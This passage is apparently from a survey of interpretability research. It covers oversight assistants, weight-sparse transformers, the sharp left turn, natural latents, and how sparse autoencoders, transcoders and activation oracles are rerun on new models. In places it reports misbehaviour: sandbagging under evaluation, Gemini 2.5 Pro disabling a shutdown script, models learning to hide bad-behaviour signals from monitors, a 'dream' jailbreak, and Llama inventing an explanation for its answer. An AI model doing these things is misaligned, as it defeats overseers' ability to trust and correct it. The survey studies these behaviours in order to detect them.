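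Steinhardt's alternative follows the "bitter lesson" from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton noticed that researchers in areas such as chess and speech recognition kept building their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but systems that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computers became faster. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, quotes Sutton's conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" to defend a different plan, which is to guide a model's training by understanding what it is learning. The lesson can be used to support both plans because it doesn't specify what to compute.

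Steinhardt wants to spend the computation on interpretability assistants, which are models trained to answer questions about another model from its activations. His plan has three steps:

1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something about the other model's internal structure. It might have to predict the effect of an intervention, or find neurons that switch a behaviour on or off.
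2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Make what it has learned readable to people, for instance by forcing it to pass information through a short list of concepts.

The plan depends on checking the answers automatically. Finding the neurons behind a behaviour may be hard, but once an assistant has proposed some, a computer can switch them off and measure what changes. Researchers can then produce more training data by spending more on computing, without hiring more people.

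There is some evidence that this works. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that assistants of this kind became more accurate and easier to interpret with more training. The assistants could also reveal things a model hid or failed to report, such as a concept researchers had implanted. Steinhardt also points to an earlier system, built from a model with 8 billion parameters, that described neurons better than the much larger GPT-4. An assistant may therefore not need to be as capable as the model it studies. But the argument about labour requires assistants to keep up as the models they study grow, and none of this evidence shows that they will.

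A more basic worry is that the assistant is another neural network. Yogesh warns that a model that puts activations into words can hallucinate the thoughts a researcher wants to monitor. Checking individual answers helps, but people would have to trust the rest.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), a more ambitious plan from Steinhardt's group, proposes training one large assistant on about 100,000 kinds of experiment, with about 10,000 inputs for each. Every experiment is a short computer program. For example, to test whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests, a program gives it tasks with and without a notice that it is being evaluated, and another AI model scores the answers. The assistant learns to predict the results and to work backwards from a result to the conditions that produce it.

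Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the true output. The program does produce that output, but it may include an AI judge's score, and the judge can be mistaken. The plan has also not yet been carried out. It would start with small tests and scale up only if training on many kinds of experiment improves performance on each. Steinhardt (2026) made much the same case in a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*. The main change since 2025 is that the assistant would learn from experiments on a model's behaviour and training as well as from its activations.

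### Where the two versions part

Both groups want methods that people can test on concrete tasks. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind list teaching AI agents to do interpretability as a promising research area, and they would welcome a complicated method that had beaten simpler ones. But they would add complexity after simple methods fail, while Steinhardt would build a large system early because he expects it to improve with scale.

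Nanda and colleagues use a proxy task to judge a method, while Steinhardt uses one to train the assistant. Training searches for ways to score well much harder than a person does, so any gap between the task and real understanding matters more for an assistant. The danger is greater if developers then train a model to satisfy the assistant, because the model may learn to deceive it.

When a new model comes out, the DeepMind team can try its simple methods within days. Transluce could keep its programs, but it would have to rerun the experiments and retrain the assistant, because the old results describe the old model. However, the assistant might find a mechanism that no researcher would have thought to test for.

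Part of the reasoning behind the pragmatic turn has been challenged since 2025. Nanda and colleagues cited superposition as one reason full reverse-engineering seemed out of reach. Cammarata now argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly and have AI agents run the experiments at scale. Nanda disputed this in October 2026. Even if Cammarata is right, other obstacles that Nanda's team listed would remain. For example, some components compensate when a researcher disables their neighbours, as some attention heads do in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

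Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic position. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully but now gave more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for the advice to start with simple methods. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, but with newer models researchers may increasingly have to look at the activations.

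## The case for general principles, and the doubt that anything current will last

The DeepMind team deals with uncertainty about future AI by staying close to the newest models and using the simplest method that works. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expects a bigger change. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues that AGI "will likely look very different from current models", so researchers should instead look for knowledge that applies beyond those models. He thinks they can get it by trying to understand neural networks completely, the goal Nanda and colleagues gave up.

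Gao compares using shallow safety techniques to fixing broken software by changing settings until the fault goes away. The fix may hold for years or fail the next day, and the person who made it can't tell which. Someone who knows why a technique works can better predict which changes to a model would break it. Gao thinks many pragmatic techniques will certainly break eventually, and that the people who use them are hoping they last long enough.

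Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, even though it is a vague goal. For example, they can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and he wants the field to reward people for moving to stronger ones even when the results look no more impressive.

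### Training a network to be readable

Gao's main example is his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained new models that are easier to understand instead of untangling existing ones. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

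The team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They removed parts of the model by freezing each part's activation at its average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction error.

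The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers which kind they are. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model can still do the task when everything outside such a circuit is frozen, but it does badly when only the circuit is frozen.

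Gao contrasts these results with Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, which has 1,664 channels (the numbers a head computes) across 26 attention heads and leaves out the MLPs. The sparse models handle behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team's test was also slightly stricter. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads at averages taken from sentences of the same type, which can still carry information about the task, while Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training data. Gao acknowledges that his team built its models to be explained, whereas Wang and colleagues explained one that already existed, and he guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models.

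Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier, and have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an announcement for a general audience, calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

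Gao thinks models that can't be scaled up are still worth studying because each could help researchers build the next. He writes that researchers would learn a lot from a fully understood GPT-1 about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. His team hopes to go as far as GPT-3. If the same circuit patterns form in sparse and dense models of every size (a version of universality), researchers could learn the patterns in a sparse model and then look for them in a frontier model. So far the team has only preliminary evidence for this. For example, the tokens that are hard to predict are mostly the same for sparse and dense models.

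The team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which kind of quotation mark to write and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If bridges work on harder behaviours, researchers could build a sparse model of only one part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception, which would take much less compute than a sparse model of all of it.

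In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated Gao's main results but presented evidence that the search for a small circuit can produce one that differs from the model's own computation. Drori used tasks in English, such as choosing the pronoun that matches a common first name. An unfaithful circuit would be a serious problem for Gao's argument, because nobody can predict when a safety technique will fail by studying a circuit that the model doesn't use, even if the circuit is readable.

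*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a sparse transformer can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But some nonzero weights lack such an explanation, even though the network was trained to be readable.

### Is full understanding possible?

In a comment on Gao's summary (leogao, 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues agree that circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large, and that people might need AI to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

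A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* went further and argued that full understanding is unattainable, whichever way Gao defines it. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, nobody could hold that much detail in their head. If it means that a person with plenty of time can answer a single question, they would still need that detail to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If good evidence is enough without proof, the commenter thinks even that is hard to get in practice, because of complications like the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that take over when others fail. The commenter added that a researcher who settles for good evidence might as well call the work pragmatic.

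The same commenter likes most of the research that goes under the ambitious label and wants it to continue alongside pragmatic work. Much of it seems to the commenter more "future-proof", meaning more likely to apply to very different AI systems. It makes sense to separate whether research will last from whether anyone can understand a whole network. Gao's argument about durability depends only on deeper explanations working for longer than shallow ones, and partial explanations can differ in depth.

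Another commenter argued for deeper understanding on grounds that would hold even if architectures stayed the same. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to select or train better models. Under that pressure, a model can learn to hide the signal while still behaving badly. Someone who understood where the behaviour came from could try to correct the cause and would rely less on the signal. The commenter thinks ambitious work could achieve that understanding with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, which may be too late if dangerous systems arrive sooner.

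### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

If deeper knowledge carries over to new models, researchers should be able to use it to make predictions about them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that researchers rarely can. He wrote that people usually discover a phenomenon by watching what models do, and interpretability researchers explain it afterwards.

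Segerie used induction heads as an example because Nanda had cited them as a sign that interpretability could help predict future systems. Researchers could see the sudden improvement in copying repeated sequences just by testing the model during training. They then used interpretability to show that the improvement coincided with the formation of the heads. The same thing happened with grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Segerie asked readers for counterexamples. He also recalled that the image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell, but that another generator, Imagen, could two months later, though no one had used interpretability to study the problem. He suggested that anyone who wants to know what future systems will do would learn more by reading new machine learning papers.

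The sparse-circuit work has since provided a counterexample. In one task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens. An attention head then treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This method is flawed because, in a very long nested list, the average should fall so low that the model writes one bracket where it needs two.

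When the team tried long lists, the model made the mistake they expected, and its errors closely tracked the weakening signal. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. More surprisingly, long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, even though the team had found the flaw by studying a sparse model.

This answers the claim that interpretability only explains things afterwards, but only a small part of Segerie's objection. The dense models already existed and were about as capable as the model the team had studied. Nobody has used a circuit in this way to predict a fault in a much more capable successor. Still, reading papers wouldn't have revealed that long lists cause this particular mistake. Interpretability has a better chance of helping to predict how a system will fail than what it will be able to do.

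### The sharp left turn

Other sceptics worry more about a change that could make interpretability irrelevant than about its record so far. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that at some point an AI will start to generalize far beyond its training and quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this the sharp left turn, and expects that whatever kept the system aligned until then will not generalize along with its abilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes his main analogy. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, but humans didn't adopt this as their goal once they could reason abstractly, and they invented condoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks abilities generalize further than alignment because failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, while nothing similar corrects its wrong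 goals.

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) uses the analogy to raise a problem for anyone who reads a model's thoughts. In its hypothetical, scientists scan brains throughout the evolution of mammals and have mostly decoded the visual cortex by the time they reach primates. Then one species suddenly invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' tools can't show them what it is thinking about topology. This would be an extreme form of reorganization, with new concepts as well as new mechanisms for old tasks.

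Soares thinks interpretability can solve the central problem after such a change only if three conditions hold:

1. The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in the new system.
2. The system's architecture happens to make it easy to aim at a concept that people choose.
3. The tools give people a deep enough understanding of the system to aim it.

He doubts all three, but still wants more people to work on interpretability because he expects it to strengthen other plans even if it falls short. The conditions also require more than durable findings. A method that reliably detected deception in a new system would be extremely useful, but it would satisfy only the first condition.

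One reader, Ben West, noted that scientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time on the brains of other animals. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the essay, replied that they do this mainly for ethical reasons, but he also said that Soares wouldn't consider a perfect understanding of GPT-3 useless. He summarized Soares's view as being that current research is nowhere near that kind of understanding, and that people will have very little time to understand the new system before someone else builds one carelessly. The objection is therefore partly about speed. If time will be short, anything people can learn in advance is worth more, provided some of it still applies.

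Researchers also disagree about whether the turn will happen. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas much faster. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect a second jump of that kind. The review replies that progress also depends on judging which ideas make sense and building on the good ones without limit, and that an AI that gained these abilities could still pull away quickly. Neither argument has much bearing on mechanisms, though, because a system could become far more capable while using most of its old circuits, or change them completely without a leap in capability.

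### Three requirements for tools that survive

Soares wrote that he would count interpretability aimed at the sharp left turn as a real attempt to solve the problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in 2022 with three requirements for research of this kind:

1. The tools have to keep working when the architecture, the training method or the system's own concepts change, without a large new investment each time.
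2. Researchers have to tie the structures they find robustly to things people understand. These could be mathematical, such as a search process, or objects in the world.
3. Researchers need a guarantee that no important or dangerous computation happens outside the structures they can interpret.

Few interpretability researchers attempt the third requirement. A tool that finds half of a model's dangerous computations may be less than half as useful as a perfect one, because developers who keep redesigning the model until the tool stops raising alarms may end up with a model whose problems are all of the kind the tool can't see. Wentworth added that understanding a hundred parts separately doesn't amount to understanding the system they form. For example, a single neuron does very simple arithmetic, but understanding that arithmetic doesn't explain how the whole network works.

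Wentworth's proposed route has two parts, selection theorems and natural abstractions. AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast episode about his research plan, covers both, along with questions such as whether bacteria and financial markets count as agents. The examples vary so widely because he wants results that hold for almost any system shaped by selection or training.

A selection theorem would prove that selection or training in a certain class of environments always produces a certain internal structure. Researchers who found that structure in one network could use the theorem to identify the feature of the environment that produced it, then work out what the same feature should produce in a different network. For example, Olah and colleagues' work suggests that a network that classifies photographs will probably learn curve detectors. A theorem would give the conditions under which a network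 must learn them, so researchers would also know when a new architecture no longer met those conditions. When Wentworth proposed this approach, he acknowledged that the theorems it needed did not exist yet.

The second part is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of minds learn roughly the same summaries of the world. Wentworth thinks of an abstraction as the information about one thing that matters for things far away from it. A driver needs to know an approaching lorry's speed and position, but not where each of its atoms is. If that kind of summary is useful to any mind, a future AI should have it too, and people could use it to connect the AI's concepts to their own. Wentworth also thinks an AI would gain no capability by using unnatural abstractions instead. The third requirement depends on this claim, which is much stronger than the claim that most minds share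 some concepts.

### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

Some of the mathematics for natural abstractions now exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagined two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with their own hidden variable, called a latent. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be certain that her latent can be calculated from Bob's alone, whatever latent he uses.

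The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. A measurement in either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature, and once it is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

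They proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. To mediate between X₁ and X₂, Bob's latent must carry everything they have in common. Each observation determines Alice's latent, so Alice's latent is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

They also proved the converse, that natural latents are the only ones in this setup with a guaranteed translation, assuming that Alice's latent also satisfies mediation. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain of a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

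Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so it matters that the results also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every degree of bias equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The same side nearly always wins both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where a fair coin flip has one bit. The theorem implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

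This result is attractive for interpretability because it doesn't depend on the details of neurons, layers or training. If people's concept of some object is a natural latent, any future AI that makes the same predictions about the relevant observations, and explains how those observations are related, must have the information in that concept somewhere in its model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in the same way whether their own concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

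But the proof leaves much of Wentworth's plan undone. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The proof also assumes that the reasoners agree in their predictions, but a far more capable AI may disagree with people in the cases where they most need to understand it. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that trained systems will tend to use natural latents internally, so they have not proved a selection theorem about neural networks. Their result bears mostly on the second requirement and does not rule out dangerous computation elsewhere.

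It also doesn't show where in a network to look. Michael Cohen raised a related objection in a 2022 comment on Soares's essay. He wrote that even if two minds share an abstraction, people also need to know the form in which a mind stores it, and he expected a long list of equally natural forms. The rotated directions in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* are a mild case of this problem. Soares praised work on natural abstractions for attempting the central problem, but he didn't believe the main hypothesis in the sense the plan needs. He thought the plan was slightly less likely to succeed than very ambitious interpretability, and that both were very unlikely to succeed.

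### Guessing the right concepts or discovering them

People who want deep, lasting knowledge also disagree about how to get it. *Why not just train for interpretability*, written as a dialogue, argues against designing a network to be readable. It argues that the world has its own natural concepts, and that a designer who imposes sparsity is guessing what they look like, much like someone drawing a map of New York without visiting the city or looking at another map. If the guess is wrong, the network will look like a mess, and the designer will learn that the guess was wrong but not how to correct it.

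A researcher from the sparse-circuit project replied that crude guesses have already helped. SAEs assume that features are sparse, and the features they found seemed closer to the true concepts than neurons did. If a guess had to be nearly right to be useful, SAEs should have found only noise. Requiring sparse connections as well made the circuits even simpler. The comparison with neurons looks weaker because Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a language model just as sparsely. The general point doesn't depend on that comparison, though, because the list-counting circuit led to a correct prediction about dense models even though sparsity was only a guess.

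The same researcher thinks the estimate of how much computing power sparse models need is pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on getting the method to work at all. The researcher also argued that a model 100 times behind the frontier in computing power would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, just as an interpretable GPT-3 from aliens would be, even if they didn't explain how to make another.

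Another commenter had spent months making a language model of DNA easier to interpret, and the experience supports both sides. Many neurons corresponded to recognizable biological patterns, which was enough for the tool the commenter wanted to build. But the commenter had also hoped to find a single neuron for each of two well-known patterns, both 22 letters long. The model instead used a group of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. A probe trained to find one direction for the whole pattern might still have appeared to succeed, and misled the researcher about how the model works.

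## How an automated method is run on a new model

A rerun is worthwhile only if it takes much less work than inventing the method did. The code, the training objective and the procedure for testing the results usually carry over to a new model, but researchers have to retrain anything they trained on the old model's activations.

Google DeepMind's work on two generations of its Gemma language models shows what carries over to a new model and what has to be redone. *Gemma Scope* (2024) presented more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, for Gemma 2. When Gemma 3 came out, the team trained a new set of SAEs, with entirely new features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, largely kept to the 2024 procedure and discuss their training in detail only where it differs.

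### Training the dictionary

The first step is to run the new model on a large amount of text and record its activations. McDougall and colleagues recorded them at three points in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data. A separate SAE then learns to rewrite the activations at each point:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

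x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and f(x) gives the strength of each feature in the dictionary. There are many more features than activations. The function σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x from the features that remain. The SAE learns the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

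Training adjusts these numbers to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero features and λ is a constant that researchers choose. If λ is 0.01, using one more feature for a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and few of them would mean anything to a person.

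For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that pulls the number of active features towards a target, such as 10 or 100. They also penalized features that were active too often. They did not have to retune most of the other settings for each model. They scaled the activations to a standard size before training, so settings that worked in one layer tended to work in others. They used the same learning rate for every run, on models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

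Other groups have also found that a recipe can be reused across models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the same settings for all its SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes running a public recipe on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 131,072 features in each dictionary and 64 active at a time. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. However, a training run that finishes without trouble doesn't show that the features are real.

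Google DeepMind publishes each Gemma 3 model in a base version and a chat version. To make an SAE for a chat version, the team took the base model's SAE and continued training it on conversations, with responses that the chat model had generated. This was faster than training from scratch, and it makes the two SAEs easy to compare. The method is sensible when one model is a finetuned copy of the other. It would be riskier if the new model's features had been reorganized, because an SAE that starts with the old features may keep some that the new model no longer uses.

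### Labelling the features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training doesn't make the directions interpretable, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. Researchers now give most of this work to a language model. They show it passages in which a direction is strongly active and ask it to describe what the passages have in common.

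They then test the description on passages that the labelling model hasn't seen. McDougall and colleagues give a language model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. If the description is "words about the sea" but the feature is also active on "desert" and "glacier", the model will wrongly exclude passages with those words, and the description will get a low score. Transluce uses a stricter test, in which a model trained for the purpose predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

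The prompts, the labelling model and the scoring code can all be reused, but the labels have to be generated again because the features in a new dictionary don't line up with those in the old one. Scores vary with the kind of feature. In Gemma 3 1B, features that were rarely active tended to get slightly better labels than common ones. A high score means only that the label predicts when the feature is active. A feature that is active on insults could help the model write them, refuse them or recognize that a user is angry.

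Labelling every feature in a large model would be a big job, even for an AI. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and a dictionary of 262,000 features at each of three points in every layer would give about 49 million features. Even at a tenth of a cent per label, labelling them all would cost about $49,000, and a new model would need a new set of labels.

### Finding the connections

To explain how a model does a task, researchers also need to know which parts pass information to which others. Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect objects by patching one path at a time. This is slow in a large model because testing each connection requires another run. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the importance of every connection at once.

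The researcher chooses a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt in which the names are different. They also choose a number *m* that measures how well the model does the task. It might be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". For a connection from component *u* to a later component *v*, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (a_u on the corrupted prompt − a_u on the clean prompt) · ∂m/∂x_v

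Here a_u is the output of *u*, and x_v is the input to *v*. The derivative ∂m/∂x_v, taken on the clean prompt, measures how much *m* would change if each number in that input rose slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. This works because each layer's output is added to the residual stream, so a change in the output of *u* is also a change in the input of *v*.

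Suppose two earlier heads, A and B, both send signals to the same later head. Each signal has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short, and the derivative is (0.5, 3).

| Connection | Clean output | Corrupted output | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From head A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 0) | −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1.0 |
| From head B | (5, 0) | (2, 0.4) | (−3, 0.4) | −3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = −0.3 |

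Replacing A's signal with the corrupted one should lower the model's preference for "Mary" by about 1.0, while replacing B's should lower it by about 0.3. The connection from A therefore ranks first, even though B's output changed more. The researcher keeps the connections with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, as the proposed circuit.

The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get derivatives. Patching 30,000 connections separately would take 30,000 runs. The method's results can be inaccurate, because a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and swapping a signal for a corrupted one may be a large change. Researchers can check the highest-ranked connections by patching them.

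The formula and the code carry over to any model with the same kind of connections. Researchers have to recalculate the scores and the graph of connections for each new model. They can often reuse the prompts, but they have to check that the new model does the task and splits the names into the same number of tokens as the old model did.

### Transcoders

A graph of heads and MLPs shows where information flows but not what that information represents, so researchers would like a graph of features instead. MLPs make this hard. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. A circuit that included all of them would be too large to read.

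A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output using only a few active features. Its reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, a direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear. The derivative then gives the exact effect of one feature on the next, even when the change is large. But the circuit describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so it matters that transcoders can break structures such as the one for addition into pieces.

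A cross-layer transcoder also lets a feature in one layer contribute to the outputs of all later layers. McDougall and colleagues found that this produces smaller graphs, because one feature can replace several near-copies in successive layers. But the transcoder is large, because it needs a set of output weights from each layer to itself and to every later layer. That is 351 sets for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The team greatly reduced the computation by writing training code that skips inactive features, and it started from single-layer models it had already trained. Even so, it released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

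For the larger models, researchers can draw graphs with ordinary transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that this can also take a lot of computation, and suggests dictionaries of 16,000 features instead of 262,000. Someone who reruns the method on a bigger model may therefore have to use a less detailed dictionary than on the smaller one.

### Assistants that read a short list of concepts

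A person still has to interpret the output of dictionaries and graphs. The interpretability assistants that Steinhardt favours instead take activations and return an answer in English. In Predictive Concept Decoders, which Huang and colleagues at Transluce introduced in December 2025, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers a question using only that list.

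The encoder is much like the first half of an SAE. It has 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 most active for each token. The decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't tailor the concepts it keeps to one answer and has to learn concepts that are useful for many questions.

Huang and colleagues trained their assistant on Llama 3.1 8B in two steps:

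1. They cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32, and the encoder compressed Llama's activations for the second 16. The decoder then had to predict the last 16 tokens from the concepts. Any text can serve as training data for this step, because the right answer is simply what comes next.
2. They froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job. They kept gender and age out of the training questions and used them as the test.

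To rerun the method on another model, researchers could reuse the web text and code, but they would have to retrain the encoder and decoder and relabel the concepts. They would also have to regenerate the examples for the second step, because these record Llama's assumptions and another model's might differ.

In one test of the trained assistant, Llama had to give a prime number it hadn't memorized, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt contained a "top-secret shortcut" with the answer. When the researchers asked Llama how it got the answer, it tended to invent a clever calculation, while the assistant was much more likely to mention the shortcut. In another test, the researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The assistant recognized what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases. Every other method they tried, including asking Llama, stayed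 below 30%.

The team trained on between 18 and 144 million tokens. The concepts became easier to label as the training data grew, but the improvement began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs that could use 50 features at a time did worse than the encoder with little data but overtook it with more than 36 million tokens. Huang and colleagues saw the same levelling off in SAEs trained to preserve a model's predictions instead of its activations, so the training objective may be the cause. The answers improved more consistently as the data grew. The assistant showed almost no awareness of the most complicated of the three tricks until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

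The short list is meant to let people check the answers, which works better in some cases than in others. Llama wrongly says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what Llama was representing besides numbers, its answers mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. In earlier experiments, suppressing date-related neurons corrected this error, so the explanation is probably right.

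The evidence for a claim about refusals is weaker. Llama's stated reason for refusing dangerous requests is usually the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. A concept related to law was among the most active for 48 of 50 requests. However, its label also includes full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad could be active on many harmless requests too. In another example, the concepts that revealed that the user was male were labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which a person reading the list might not connect with gender.

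### Activation oracles

An activation oracle leaves out the list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, finetuned a copy of a model to answer questions about activations that they insert directly into its prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, they add the activation they want to study to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

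h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

In this formula, h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation under study, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The scaling gives activations from different layers a similar strength, so researchers don't have to tune it for each layer.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words before or after the activations. Adding more kinds of example generally helped. Karvonen and colleagues tried 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of them.

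An oracle may need no retraining when a developer finetunes the model it was made for. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles only on the original models, then used them on finetuned copies, some of which hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the team finetuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then asked the oracle about each person's tastes, giving it activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. On open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. The finetuned models themselves could answer over 80% of these questions.

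The oracle also guesses when it lacks an answer, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. It gives no list of concepts to check, so a user can't see where an answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, without using any information about the model's reasoning. The paper's remedies include training on better conversations, reading activations from several layers at once, and training on text written by the model under study. The last remedy would add work to a rerun, because a new model would have to write its own text.

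### Natural language autoencoders

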